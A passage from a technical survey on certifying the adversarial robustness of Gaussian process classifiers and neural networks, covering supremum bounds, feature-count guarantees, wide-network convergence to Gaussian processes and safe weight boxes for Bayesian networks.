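| Required probability | Achieved with Borell–TIS | Achieved with the sampled quantile | Share of true safe set found with Borell–TIS | Share found with the sampled quantile |
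|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.997 | 0.500 | 69.8% | 78.8% |
| 0.9 | 1.000 | 0.900 | 63.0% | 74.6% |
| 0.99 | 1.000 | 0.990 | 54.5% | 70.9% |
| 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 48.7% | 68.3% |

The Borell–TIS bound is too high because it allows for the supremum varying as much as a standard Gaussian variable, which has a standard deviation of 1, when the supremum's actual standard deviation here was 0.32. But its guarantee covers the continuous domain, while the quantile's covers only the 15,129 grid points. That advantage is partly theoretical, since Oh and colleagues estimate the expected supremum from 1,000 functions sampled on the same grid. A strict proof would need an upper bound on the expected supremum, for which Dudley's integral is the obvious candidate.

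### Counting crossings

For smooth GPs, the probability of exceeding a level can be bounded without Dudley's integral or sampling. In one dimension this approach is called the Rice method, and *Level crossings and other level functionals of stationary Gaussian processes* explains the idea behind it. A path that starts below a level and later exceeds it must cross it upwards at least once. The probability that a path does this is therefore at most the expected number of upward crossings, which is an ordinary integral.

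On the two-point model, the method gives a bound on φ₁ that matches the true value to the precision of the table. The drop h is zero at x*, and we can follow it left to 0.8 and right to 1.2. On each side, upward crossings of 0.5 outnumber downward ones by one if h ends above 0.5, and the numbers are equal otherwise. The expected number of upward crossings is therefore the probability of ending above 0.5 plus the expected number of downward crossings. Downward crossings are rare enough to ignore, because a function that has dropped by 0.5 over so short a distance is still falling steeply. The probabilities of ending above 0.5 at the two ends are 0.0137 and 0.0032, so φ₁ is at most their sum, 0.017.

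Azaïs and Wschebor (2008), in *A general expression for the distribution of the maximum*, prove a version for several dimensions. Their upper bound holds at every level. They know of no such guarantee for a popular approximation based on the Euler characteristic, a count of the pieces and holes in the region above the level. The bound adds up an integral for every face of the set, including its edges and corners, and a box in ten dimensions has 59,049 of these. They find the integrals manageable when the GP behaves the same way at every point and in every direction. A posterior doesn't, because its variance depends on where the data are. Their conditions also rule out points where the variance is zero, as it is for h at x*. A verifier could instead apply the bound to −f to bound the probability that a drawn function becomes negative anywhere in T.

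Other recent work on suprema is less useful for certificates. *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) relies on majorizing measures, a refinement of Dudley's integral that gives the expected supremum of any GP to within a constant factor. *Robust Surrogate-Based Bayesian Inference via Sampling-Based Adaptive Active Learning (SALE)* (2026) combines Dudley's integral with Borell–TIS in a lemma but leaves the constant in front of the integral unspecified. Constants matter little for showing how fast an error grows or shrinks, but in the two-point model, lowering the factor in J from 8.1 to its true value of about 0.4 would extend the range of Theorem 1 from γ = 0.03 to roughly 0.35.

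## Guarantees that hold for every input, not only near one test point

Each of Blaas and colleagues' decision certificates covers one set of inputs around one test point. To learn before deployment how a classifier will behave, a user has to run the certification on a sample of test inputs and calculate the share that pass. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) defines a network's robustness over a dataset as this share. If all 50 inputs in a random sample pass, the user can be 95% confident that at least 94% of future inputs from the same source would pass. But the user doesn't know which inputs would fail, and the 94% figure doesn't apply if an attacker also picks the starting input.

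No classifier that uses both classes can be guaranteed to keep its decision under small changes to every possible input, because some inputs always lie just on either side of the boundary between the classes. Smith, Grosse and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial vulnerability bounds for Gaussian process classification*, therefore ask how much an attacker must change an input to turn a confident decision for one class into a confident decision for the other. In their example, a self-driving car should stop if it is only 55% sure that a traffic light is green, so the dangerous change is from 99% sure of red to 99% sure of green.

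### Counting changed features

The attacker in this work can change only a few input features but can set them to any permitted values, roughly like someone who puts stickers on a road sign. The guarantee is a lower bound on how many features the attacker must change to cause a confident misclassification. It holds everywhere in the domain, a box containing all permitted inputs.

Smith and colleagues call a decision confident if the posterior mean is below the 5th percentile or above the 95th percentile of its values at the training points. The distance between these two values is the gap that the attacker has to cross. They avoid fixed probabilities such as 5% and 95% because a model could then appear robust just by keeping all its outputs close to one half. (They put the latent distance between those two probabilities at 2.94 for the logistic link. It is actually 5.89, but the percentile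 thresholds don't depend on it.)

The algorithm bounds how far each feature can move the posterior mean, then adds up the largest of these bounds. It relies on the squared exponential kernel being a product of one factor per feature, so changing one feature leaves the other factors the same.

1. Choose a feature and cut its range into slices.
2. For every consecutive run of slices, find the most that each training point's term in the posterior mean could rise as the feature moves through the run.
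3. Multiply each rise by the kernel factors for the other features and add up the results. This gives a weighted sum of bumps over the other features.
4. Bound the highest value of that sum, and keep the largest bound over all runs.
5. Repeat with the training labels negated, to cover movement in the opposite direction.
6. Do the same for every feature, sort the bounds from largest to smallest, and add them until the total reaches the gap. The number of bounds added is the guarantee.

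Adding the bounds is sound because each one holds from any starting input, including one where other features have already changed. (The journal version's statement of this lemma picks the first total below the gap, but its proof correctly uses the first total to reach it.)

A two-feature version of the earlier model shows the calculation. Place the training inputs at (−1, −1) and (1, 1), with labels −1 and +1, the same kernel and noise variance, and a domain from −1 to 1 in each feature. The weights are ±0.924 and the means at the training inputs are ±0.908, so the gap is 1.815. Moving the first feature from −1 to 1 raises the mean by

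0.799 × (k(x₂, 1) + k(x₂, −1)),

where x₂ is the second feature. This is largest at x₂ = 0, where it equals 0.970. The second feature has the same bound by symmetry. One feature can't cross the gap, but two bounds add up to 1.939, so the guarantee is two features.

### Finding the highest point of a sum of bumps

In step 4, the verifier evaluates the sum on a grid and allows for a higher peak between grid points. If all the weights are positive, the worst case is a single bump centred as far as possible from the grid. With grid spacing s, lengthscale ℓ and d remaining features, the true maximum is at most

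(largest grid value) × exp(s²d/(8ℓ²)).

In the example, a grid with spacing 0.5 raises the bound from 0.970 to 1.000, which doesn't affect the guarantee.

A grid over hundreds of features is impossible, so Smith and colleagues project the training points onto a few principal components, the directions in which the points vary most. A projection never increases the distance between two points, so it never lowers a kernel value. The maximum of a positively weighted sum of kernel values after projection is therefore an upper bound on the original maximum. The bound may be loose if the discarded directions matter.

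Negative weights can arise when a run crosses a whole slice. The verifier pairs each negative bump with a nearby positive one and replaces both with a single positive bump whose peak has the same position and height as the peak of their sum. Smith and colleagues prove that this bump is never below the sum.

Slicing matters because different training points may produce their largest rises at different values of the feature. Smith and colleagues describe four equal bumps in a row with little overlap. Moving along the row can raise the mean by about 1, but without slices the bound is 4, because the method adds the rises from all four bumps. With three slices, the bound for a path from the first slice to the last is below 1.5. The number of runs grows with the square of the number of slices. On a credit approval dataset, six slices lowered the bound for the most influential feature from 2.48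 to 2.08, just under the gap of 2.13. A hundred slices lowered it only to 1.88 and took 335 seconds instead of 53.

Bounding several features together would give a tighter bound than adding separate ones. In *Adversarial Vulnerability Bounds for Gaussian Process Classification*, the preprint of the same work, Smith, Grosse and colleagues (2019) tried this on a problem with three features. Changing two features could move the mean by at most 3.94, less than the gap of 3.97, so an attacker had to change all three. The largest movement in a million random two-feature changes was 3.49. However, the computation needed for a joint bound grows exponentially with the number of features changed together, so the other experiments add separate bounds.

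### Lengthscale and accuracy

The lengthscale ℓ controls how quickly the kernel exp(−‖x − x′‖²/(2ℓ²)) falls with distance. Smith and colleagues scale each feature to run from 0 to 1. If the training points lie in that range, changing one feature alters a kernel value by at most about 10% of its maximum at ℓ = 2.154, and by 0.5% at ℓ = 10. A longer lengthscale therefore limits the effect of each feature, but it also brings the two confidence thresholds closer together.

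They trained a model to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s, using 1,000 images, 475 pixels from each and four inducing points.

| Lengthscale | Accuracy | Pixels an attacker must change | Gap between thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.154 | 90.5% | 15 | 12.525 |
| 10.000 | 100% | 76 | 4.916 |
| 21.544 | 100% | 44 | 3.534 |
| 46.416 | 99.0% | 58 | 2.541 |

The gap shrinks by a factor of 2.5 between the first two rows, but the average bound for the pixels counted falls from about 0.84 to 0.065. Accuracy does not fall as robustness increases in this comparison, although 0s and 1s are among the easiest digits to tell apart.

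The guarantees are much smaller on harder tasks. The next table compares the GP with logistic regression, a linear classifier, using 100 training points for each task.

| Task | Features | Changes needed, GP | Changes needed, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 3s and 5s, 8 by 8 pixels | 43 | 3 | 2 |
| Credit approval | 14 | 3 | 1 |
| Forged banknotes | 4 | 2, at some lengthscales | 1 |
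| Spam | 57 | 1 | 1 |

A guarantee that an attacker must change at least one feature is useless, because every attack does that. Both spam filters were over 85% accurate, but that accuracy gave no protection here.

For the 3s and 5s, the GP was over 80% accurate with a guarantee of three pixels, while logistic regression was about 70% accurate with a guarantee of two. The preprint also reports 84.5% accuracy for logistic regression on the same task with weaker regularisation (a smaller penalty on large weights), so a fair conclusion is that logistic regression had to give up more accuracy for its guarantee than the GP did.

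The banknote model was more robust at the shortest lengthscale than at intermediate ones. When the lengthscale is very short, changing one feature can move an input away from all the training data. The posterior mean returns to zero there, which prevents a confident misclassification but leaves the input close to the decision boundary.

### Fewer inducing points, stronger guarantees

The bound loosens with more training points, so Smith and colleagues often replace the data with a few inducing points. These results are for the credit dataset, with 400 training points and 100 slices.

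| Inducing points | Accuracy | Features an attacker must change | Bound for one feature | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 2 | 1.62 | 2.28 |
| 4 | 80% | 2 | 1.88 | 2.13 |
| 6 | 82% | 1 | 2.64 | 1.94 |
| 8 | 82% | 1 | 23.22 | 1.44 |
| 10 | 82% | 1 | 70.77 | 1.33 |

Gaining three percentage points of accuracy meant losing the entire guarantee. The bound is very loose with eight or ten inducing points, but the vulnerability is real, since a search of five million pairs of inputs found confident misclassifications with a single changed feature in every model with six or more inducing points. With two inducing points, the same search found them only when three features changed, one more than the guaranteed number.

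On 3s and 5s, going from two inducing points to five raised accuracy from 78% to over 90% and lowered the guarantee from three pixels to two. The pattern reversed in separating the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, where only the model with 128 inducing points reached a guarantee of two pixels. A smaller model isn't always safer, so a user has to compute the guarantee for each candidate.

Attacks roughly indicate how tight the guarantees are. Smith and colleagues attacked 470 confidently classified images of 0s and 1s by repeatedly choosing the pixel with the steepest gradient and searching for its most damaging value. The best attack changed five pixels, and the guaranteed lower bound for that model was three, so the true minimum number of pixels is between three and five. On a synthetic dataset with eight features, the upper bound on the change from altering one feature was 0.220, and a brute-force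 search found a change of 0.144.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The largest gap in the guarantee is that it doesn't cover ordinary changes of class. In the two-feature example, the mean at (1, 0.9) is 0.899, almost as high as at the positive training input. Changing the first feature to −1 lowers the mean to −0.028, so changing one feature is enough to change the decision, although a confident misclassification requires changing both. By construction, about 90% of training points lie between the two thresholds, and the guarantee doesn't directly cover inputs like them.

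The bounds for individual features can still help with these inputs. For an input with posterior mean μ, a verifier can add up the bounds, largest first, until the total reaches |μ|. Changing fewer features than the number of bounds added can't alter the class. If the thresholds are equally far from zero, this number is at most about half the published one, rounded up, for an input exactly at a threshold. For the best model of 0s and 1s, that is 38 pixels instead of 76.

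The method also ignores the posterior variance. Smith and colleagues argue that their bound still applies to averaged probabilities, because averaging only moves a prediction towards one half. This is correct for crossings between fixed probability thresholds on opposite sides of one half, since a confident averaged prediction requires an even more extreme mean. But the bound doesn't cover every change in averaged probability. In the original two-point model, moving from x = 1 to x = 1.4 raises the mean by 0.002, but the variance also grows, which lowers the averaged probability from 0.805 to 0.792.

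The guarantee also doesn't cover small changes to every feature, which the boxes of Patanè and colleagues describe. The method handles only two classes. With more, the probability of a class can fall even when its latent mean rises, because another class's latent mean may rise faster. Other kernels are possible, but they can loosen the bound. Smith and colleagues enclosed the exponential kernel, which gives rougher functions, between sums of seven squared exponential kernels. On a small digit task with 35 pixels, the bound for one pixel was 5.74, larger than the gap of 3.18, so there was no useful guarantee. With the squared exponential kernel, the bound was 1.88 and the gap was 2.44.

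### A bound from the closest pair of training points

Maeshima and Otsuka (2024), in *Robustness Bounds on the Successful Adversarial Examples*, use much less information about the model. Their upper bound on an attack's chance of success depends on the size of the perturbation, the kernel, and the distance between the two closest training points with different labels. A user can therefore compute it before any test input arrives.

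The probability is over one function drawn from the posterior, evaluated at one fixed input near a training point. For a positive training point, the attack succeeds if the drawn function is negative at the perturbed input. If the posterior at that input has mean μ and variance v, the attack succeeds with probability Φ(−μ/√v), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

Two training inputs lie one unit apart in the plane and have opposite labels, which the model treats as exact observations. The kernel is the one from the earlier example. If the attacker moves the positive input 0.3 units straight towards the negative one, the attack succeeds with probability 0.0012. Moving it the same distance at 45 degrees to that line raises the probability to 0.0052. The mean is higher on the diagonal, but so is the variance, because the perturbed input is further from the line through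 the data. A bound that uses only the size of the perturbation must hold for the worst direction.

The theorem also assumes that the posterior mean at the perturbed input is still positive. For a two-class GP, this means that the averaged decision hasn't changed, which is what a decision certificate would have to prove. If the two training inputs were only 0.5 apart, a move of 0.3 straight towards the negative one would pass the midpoint and make the mean negative. The theorem excludes this case, where the attacker does best.

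The result therefore gives pointwise confidence, which suits only a system that draws a fresh function for each query. Maeshima and Otsuka report that an experiment on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, supported their theory. However, the proof of one lemma in the preprint needs an inequality between kernel values that the main theorem doesn't list as a condition. Users should check that inequality before relying on the bound, or compute Φ(−μ/√v) directly if they know the perturbed input.

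### What a user learns before deployment

| Method | What the user knows before deployment | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Local certificates on test inputs | The share of a sample that no permitted change can misclassify | Whether the next input would pass |
| Bounds of Smith and colleagues | How many features an attacker must change to cause a confident misclassification, from any input | Whether fewer changes can alter a less confident decision |
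| Bound of Maeshima and Otsuka | A limit on the chance that one drawn function fails at one perturbed training input, if the conditions hold | Whether the same function fails at another input |

If attackers can change only a few features, the bounds of Smith and colleagues are the most informative of the three for choosing between models. A buyer could require a guarantee that covers changes to three features and reject any spam filter without one, even without knowing which emails will arrive. When many features change slightly, only local certificates, of these methods, prove anything about the averaged decision.

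Proofs that cover the whole input domain have also improved for neural networks, again by requiring confident predictions. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) handles networks with 500 ReLUs (units that replace negative values with zero), while the previous best method reached 15. It also weakens the earlier definition of confidence-based robustness, which even networks that seemed secure could fail to meet.

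Another option is to do most of the verification before deployment and then run a quick check on each prediction. Globally robust neural networks do this with a certification function that tests whether a perturbation of a given size could alter the output. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, showed that attackers could exploit errors in earlier implementations of this check. Some of those implementations relied on power iteration, an approximation method that doesn't guarantee a sound bound. Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language that supports machine-checked proofs, and proved that the code meets its specification.

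## Carrying a Gaussian process guarantee over to a neural network

Many classifiers in use are neural networks, and a GP certificate is useful for them only if the network behaves enough like the GP. A network with random weights approaches a GP as the number of units in each layer goes to infinity. Whether a certificate still holds for a finite network depends on how much the network differs from the GP at its actual width and on how it was trained.

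### Why wide networks behave like Gaussian processes

A network with one hidden layer of m units computes

f(x) = v₁act(u₁) + … + vₘact(uₘ),

where each uⱼ is a weighted sum of the input's coordinates, act is the activation function and the vⱼ are output weights. Suppose all the weights are independent Gaussian variables with mean zero, and each vⱼ has variance 1/m. The m terms are then independent and have the same distribution, and the variance of their sum doesn't depend on m. By the central limit theorem, f(x) becomes Gaussian as m grows. The same argument applies to the values of f at any finite list of inputs, which is all that the definition of a GP requires. The limiting covariance is

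K(x, x′) = E[act(u) act(u′)],

where u and u′ are the sums that one hidden unit computes for x and x′.

*Lifting Finite-Sample Gaussian Approximation of Wide Neural Networks to Functional Convergence* (Wiederhold, Ayday and Ghoshdastidar, 2026) credits Neal with establishing this for one hidden layer in 1996, and Lee et al. and Matthews et al. with extending it to deep networks in 2018. The argument repeats from layer to layer in a deep network because, once the units in one layer behave like independent draws from a GP, the sums in the next layer again have many nearly independent terms.

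### The ReLU kernel

For networks of ReLUs, the expectation has a closed form. Let σ_w² set the variance of the weights and σ_b² that of the biases (constants added to each sum), and let d be the number of input coordinates. The kernel starts from the dot product of the two inputs,

k₀(x, x′) = σ_b² + σ_w² (x · x′)/d,

and each hidden layer transforms it once:

kₗ(x, x′) = σ_b² + (σ_w²/2π) √(kₗ₋₁(x, x) kₗ₋₁(x′, x′)) (sin β + (π − β) cos β).

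Here β is the angle whose cosine is the correlation between the two inputs in the previous layer, kₗ₋₁(x, x′)/√(kₗ₋₁(x, x) kₗ₋₁(x′, x′)). A network with two hidden layers has the kernel k₂.

With no biases, two inputs at right angles have a correlation of 0 before the first hidden layer, 0.318 after it and 0.494 after the second. Different inputs therefore become more correlated as depth increases.

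The kernel bounds described earlier need an inner function φ, an outer function ψ and a way of maximising weighted sums of φ. Cardelli and colleagues first rescale every image to length one. This makes k₀(x, x) the same for every image, so the kernel depends on its inputs only through their dot product, which serves as φ. A weighted sum of dot products is itself one dot product,

c₁(x · x₁) + … + cₙ(x · xₙ) = x · (c₁x₁ + … + cₙxₙ),

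and over a box it is largest when each coordinate of x sits at the end of its interval that matches the sign of the corresponding coefficient. The outer function is convex for any number of layers, so a chord and a tangent enclose it as before.

The supplement doesn't address the fact that an image rescaled to length one no longer has that length after an attacker changes some pixels. Rescaling it again would make φ a non-linear function of the pixels, and leaving it alone would make the simplified kernel wrong. Without biases, changing an image's length multiplies every function's value at that image by the same factor. This can't change the class, but it does change the size of the drop in value that φ₁ measures. The effect is small for a small patch, but a strict proof would have to bound it.

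### Which network the posterior describes

Conditioning the GP on data corresponds to applying Bayes' rule to the infinitely wide network. The posterior probability of any event is a ratio of two averages over the prior:

(average of the likelihood over draws for which the event happens)/(average of the likelihood over all draws).

If the network's prior tends to the GP's, both averages and their ratio tend to the GP's values. The GP posterior therefore describes a very wide network under exact Bayesian inference over all its weights.

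Most networks learn by gradient descent instead, starting from random weights and repeatedly adjusting them to reduce the error on the training data. Very wide networks trained in this way also tend to a GP, but usually a different one. Its randomness comes from the starting weights, and it depends on a second kernel, the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much adjusting the weights to change the output at one input also changes it at another. For one hidden layer without biases, Mosig García, Agazzi and Trevisan (2025), in *Quantitative convergence of trained single layer neural networks to Gaussian processes*, give it as

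k(x, x′) = K(x, x′) + ((x · x′)/d) E[act′(u) act′(u′)],

where act′ is the slope of the activation function. The first term comes from training the output weights and the second from training the hidden ones.

Write f₀ for the random function that the network computes before training, X for the training inputs and y for their labels. After long training on squared error, the limiting function is

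f(x) = f₀(x) + k(x, X) k(X, X)⁻¹ (y − f₀(X)).

If training changed only the output weights, k would equal K, and this formula would produce draws from the ordinary GP posterior with no observation noise. Training the hidden weights as well makes k differ from K. The variance at each input is then at least as large as under the noise-free GP posterior, which already uses the correction that minimizes variance.

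The mean also shifts, which moves the decision boundary. For example, a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs and no biases can be trained on three inputs of length one in the plane, at angles of 0°, 60° and 120°, with labels +1, −1 and −1. The mean changes sign at 28.9° under Bayesian inference without noise and at 30.2° under gradient descent. The two averaged predictors therefore put an input at 29.5° in different classes, although the architecture, data and initial weight distribution are the same. A certificate computed from the GP posterior would be wrong for the network trained by gradient descent, even at infinite width.

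### The MNIST patch study

In the same paper as their bound on the supremum, Cardelli and colleagues used the ReLU kernel to study wide networks. They trained GPs by label regression on MNIST, a set of 28 by 28 images of handwritten digits. Accuracy on the full test set rose from 77% with 100 training images to 95% with 2,000. They did most of their analysis on the best model trained on 1,000 images, whose kernel corresponds to two hidden layers with σ_w² = 3.19 and σ_b² = 0.

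They took three random test images and used SIFT to pick out up to five prominent patches in each, 14 in all. For each patch, T contained the images that differ from the original only inside that patch, by at most γ per pixel. For a range of values of δ, they computed the upper bound on φ₁, the probability that a drawn function's output for the correct class drops by more than δ somewhere in T.

At γ = 0.05, most of the 14 patches had similar bounds. Raising γ to 0.15 almost doubled the bounds for some patches and barely changed others. The order also changed, so a patch that looked safer than another at one value of γ could look riskier at the other. A patch's prominence according to SIFT had no clear relationship with its bound, and the researchers advise caution about attacks and defences that rely on such rankings.

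These comparisons are between upper bounds, which can be many times larger than the true probabilities. A patch with twice the bound isn't necessarily twice as dangerous, and part of the reordering may come from the bound loosening at different rates for different patches. Each result also applies only to an attacker who changes a single patch.

All of these measurements were made on GPs. Cardelli and colleagues call the analysis "exact for GPs, but only approximate for fully-connected NNs". "Exact" here means that the guarantee applies to the GP itself, although the bounds are loose. The analysis is approximate for networks because it applies to them only through weak convergence, which means that as the layers widen, the probability of an event under the network tends to its probability under the GP, apart from borderline events. Weak convergence alone doesn't give the size of the error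 for a network with 500 or 5,000 units.

### From a distance to a failure probability

To certify a real network, a verifier must measure how far the network is from the GP. Most recent work uses the 2-Wasserstein distance, which is the root mean square difference between network outputs and GP outputs when random draws from the two are paired to make that difference as small as possible. For several inputs, the difference within each pair is the Euclidean length of the vector of output differences across all the inputs.

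Suppose the distance is at most w. By Markov's inequality, the paired draws differ by r or more with probability at most (w/r)². If the GP's draw is above r at every chosen input and the pair differ by less than r, the network's draw is above zero at all of them. So

P(network fails somewhere) ≤ P(GP is at or below r somewhere) + (w/r)².

With w = 0.05 and a safety margin of r = 0.2, the added term is (0.05/0.2)² = 0.0625.

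The guarantee for the network depends on the GP exceeding the decision boundary by a margin. For a network within 0.05 of the two-point model at x* = 1, the GP is negative with probability 0.0015 and below a margin of 0.2 with probability 0.010. The bound on the probability that the network is negative is therefore 0.010 + 0.0625 = 0.073. A margin of 0.3 gives a slightly lower bound of 0.052. Even this is about 35 times the GP's own probability of being negative, although a distance of 0.05 is small compared with the GP's mean of 0.896.

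No argument that uses only the distance can reduce the added term. A network that matches the GP exactly in 93.75% of draws and is 0.2 lower in the rest is within 0.05 of the GP, and it reaches the full 0.0625. The added term is larger for a guarantee about drops from x*, because errors at x* and at x can both contribute to a drop. A margin of 0.2 in the size of the drop then adds 0.125.

Guarantees for averaged decisions lose much less when carried over to a network. The probit link has a maximum slope of 0.4, so if the network is within 0.05 of the GP at an input, its averaged class probability is within 0.02 of the GP's. In the two-point model with γ = 0.5, the first lower bound on the class probability was 0.694. A network within 0.05 of the model at each input in T would therefore have an averaged probability of at least 0.674 throughout T. The distance bound also only needs to hold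 at each input separately, because the averaged decision at an input doesn't depend on the function's values elsewhere.

### How wide a network has to be

Wiederhold and colleagues restate a bound by Basteri and Trevisan for networks with one hidden layer. For a ReLU network with m hidden units and a single input where the limiting variance is 1, the distance is at most √(5/m), so 2,000 units are enough to guarantee a distance of at most 0.05. Reducing the added failure probability to one in a million at a margin of 0.2 requires a distance of 0.0002, which takes 125 million units under this bound.

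The bound grows with the number of inputs, and Wiederhold and colleagues show that for polynomial activations it grows at most in proportion to the square root of that number. If the bound grew at that rate for ReLUs, keeping the distance at 0.05 over a grid of 2,025 points, as in the earlier regression experiment, would take about four million units.

Faster rates exist, but their constants are harder to determine. For Gaussian weights, *Wide neural networks with general weights* (2026) notes that earlier work had improved the bound to the order of 1/n₁ + … + 1/n_L, where the nⱼ are the widths of the hidden layers. The narrowest layer contributes the most to this sum. For example, layers of 1,000, 1,000 and 50 units give a sum of 0.022, of which the 50-unit layer contributes 0.020.

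All these bounds apply to a finite list of inputs, but probabilistic safety concerns every point in T. Agreement at every finite list doesn't guarantee agreement on all of T. For example, suppose a random function equals a GP except for a downward spike of depth 10 and width 1/m at a random place in T. For any fixed list of inputs, the chance that the spike touches one of them goes to zero as m grows, so the function converges to the GP at every finite list. But every draw still falls 10 below the GP somewhere in T.

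Wide networks don't behave like this in the limit. Wiederhold and colleagues cite two 2021 results, by Bracale and colleagues and by Hanin, which prove that the networks converge as whole functions but don't give a rate. Others have since proved rates, which Wiederhold and colleagues list with the rates for finite sets of inputs. The last column below is calculated from the rates.

| Inputs covered | Network | The error bound shrinks like | Widening needed to halve the bound |
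|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed finite list | Any depth, activations with bounded slope, such as ReLU | m^(−1/2) | 4 times |
| The unit sphere in d dimensions | One hidden layer, activations with bounded slope | Slightly slower than m^(−1/(8d−2)) | More than 10¹⁸⁸⁷ times for d = 784 |
| A ball | Any depth, smooth activations | m^(−1/8) | 256 times |
| Any closed and bounded set | One hidden layer, polynomial activations | m^(−1/2) | 4 times |

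The last row is the new result from Wiederhold and colleagues. It bounds the largest difference over the set, which is what a verifier needs. Polynomial activations help because they make the whole network a polynomial of fixed degree, which can't have a tall, narrow spike between grid points. But people rarely build classifiers with polynomial activations. Among the table's results for whole functions, only the one for the sphere covers ReLUs, and its rate is useless in practice for images of 784 pixels.

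### After training

The rates above are for networks with random, untrained weights, which serve as the prior in Bayesian inference. The error can be much larger for the posterior. Suppose the network and the GP agree to within τ on both of the prior averages in the ratio above, and let Z be the GP's average likelihood, the probability its prior gives to the observed labels. Their posterior probabilities can then differ by as much as 2τ/Z. With 1,000 training images, even a prior that predicted each label with probability 0.9, given the labels before it, would have Z = 0.9¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁴⁶. This is a worst case, and the real error may be far smaller, but a verifier needs more than the rate for the prior to show that.

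Mosig García and colleagues prove that for a network with one hidden layer of width m trained by gradient descent, the squared 2-Wasserstein distance from its limiting GP at a test input shrinks at least as fast as (log m)/m, up to a constant. The bound still holds for training times that grow as a power of m. For a fixed margin, the added failure probability shrinks at the same rate because it depends on the squared distance.

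Two of the assumptions they call mild limit where the theorem applies. The activation function must be bounded, which excludes ReLU, and the width must exceed a threshold that grows roughly with the cube of the number of training inputs. For 1,000 training inputs with labels of ±1, coordinates of typical size 1 and the tanh activation (a smooth curve from −1 to 1), the stated condition requires more than a trillion hidden units. Much narrower networks may well be close to the infinite-width limit, but the theorem doesn't prove that they are. It also covers only a single test input, so at best it supports a statement about averaged decisions. That statement would apply to the GP defined by the tangent kernel instead of the usual posterior.

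### Finite networks as mixtures of Gaussian processes

Another approach starts from the actual finite network and builds a Gaussian model to fit it. *Finite Neural Networks as Mixtures of Gaussian Processes* (Adams, Patanè and colleagues, 2024) does this for networks of any width and depth with random weights, trained or untrained. Here, a trained network has an approximate posterior over its weights, such as the simple distribution that variational inference fits to the exact posterior. The method also covers dropout, which switches units off at random. Weights may depend on each other within a layer but must be independent across layers.

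The output of a finite network is generally not Gaussian, so a single GP can't always approximate it closely, but a mixture of GPs can. Sampling from a mixture means picking a component at random with fixed probabilities, then sampling from that component. The algorithm builds the mixture one layer at a time.

1. Multiply the input by the first layer's weights. If these are Gaussian, the result is Gaussian.
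2. Replace this distribution with a finite set of points, each carrying the probability of the region nearest to it.
3. Apply the activation function to each point, which is now exact.
4. Multiply by the next layer's weights. Each point gives one Gaussian, and together they form a mixture.
5. If there are too many components, group those with similar means and merge each group into one Gaussian. Then return to step 2 for the next layer.

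Steps 2 and 5 introduce errors, and both have computable bounds. A later layer can stretch an earlier error by at most the steepest slope of its activation function times the root mean square size of its weight matrix. The total bound is therefore

new error bound = stretch × (old error bound + merging error + discretisation error),

applied once per layer. More points and less merging make the bound as small as the user likes, so for any ε there is a mixture within ε of the network at a chosen finite set of inputs. In the worst case, the number of points grows exponentially with the width of the layer. In practice, Adams and colleagues find that most of the variance lies in a few units, and the others need only one point each.

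The proven bounds are much larger than the measured errors. The next table gives averages over 100 test inputs, with each distance divided by the root mean square size of the output. The last column gives the margin, in the same units, that keeps the added failure probability to at most 0.05 by Markov's inequality.

| Network | Measured distance | Proven bound | Margin needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one hidden layer of 128 units, variational | 0.0006 | 0.053 | 0.24 |
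| MNIST, two hidden layers of 128 units, variational | 0.0013 | 0.45 | 2.0 |
| CIFAR-10, fixed convolutional layers followed by two variational layers of 128 units | 0.049 | 2.36 | 10.5 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional layers with dropout followed by one variational layer of 32 units | 0.27 | 180 | 805 |

The bound is good enough to use for a network with one hidden layer. With two hidden layers, the margin would have to be twice the typical size of the output, which few predictions could meet. From the first network to the second, the measured distance roughly doubled, but the proven bound grew more than eightfold. Much of this widening gap comes from the stretch factors, which are calculated as if every layer amplified errors as much as its weights allow. Most of the variational networks in the experiments were close to a single Gaussian, but dropout networks needed many Gaussian components.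 Increasing the number of components from 10 to 10,000 lowered the proven bound for a one-layer MNIST dropout network from 0.94 to 0.36.

The approximation still covers only the chosen inputs. Adams and colleagues say that applications such as adversarial robustness may need it to cover closed and bounded sets of inputs, and they leave this extension to future research. A verifier could in principle cover all of T by using a grid of chosen inputs. If every point of T is within h of a grid point, and L is the steepest slope of the drawn network, then the network's output differs by at most Lh between any point of T and its nearest grid point. Bounds on the size of the weights limit how often L is large, so adding a second margin and a second small probability of failure would extend the guarantee to the points between grid points.

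The obstacle is the size of the grid, which grows exponentially with the number of pixels an attacker can change. Suppose the attacker can change ten pixels by up to 0.15 each. With three grid values per pixel, every possible pixel value is within 0.05 of a grid value, but the output can still differ by up to 0.16 times the slope between an input and the nearest grid point. This grid has 3¹⁰, or 59,049, inputs, and the mixture has to approximate the network's outputs at all of them jointly. For a patch of 25 pixels, the same spacing requires about 850 billion inputs.

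## Certifying a Bayesian neural network directly

A verifier can also work directly with the distribution over the network's weights, without a Gaussian process. Probabilistic safety is then the posterior probability that the weights are safe, meaning that the network gives acceptable outputs on all of T. Deciding whether even one setting of the weights is safe is NP-complete, so the full set of safe settings is infeasible to compute for a realistic network. But the probability of any part of that set is a lower bound on probabilistic safety. *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, 2020) uses this bound to turn the problem into a search for boxes of weights that contain only safe settings.

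### Finding safe boxes

The method has four steps.

1. Draw a setting of the weights from the posterior and put a box around it, so that each weight has its own interval.
2. Bound the network's output over every input in T and every setting in the box at once.
3. Keep the box if the whole output range is acceptable, and discard it otherwise.
4. Repeat, then compute the posterior probability of all the boxes kept.

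If the weights are independent and Gaussian, the probability of a box is the product of the probabilities that each weight falls in its interval.

A network with one hidden unit is enough to show the calculation. Let

f(x) = v·ReLU(wx) − 0.5,

where w and v are independent Gaussian weights with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1. T runs from 0.8 to 1.2, and a drawn network is safe if f is positive throughout T. We take the box that extends two standard deviations each way from the mean, so w and v both lie between 0.8 and 1.2.

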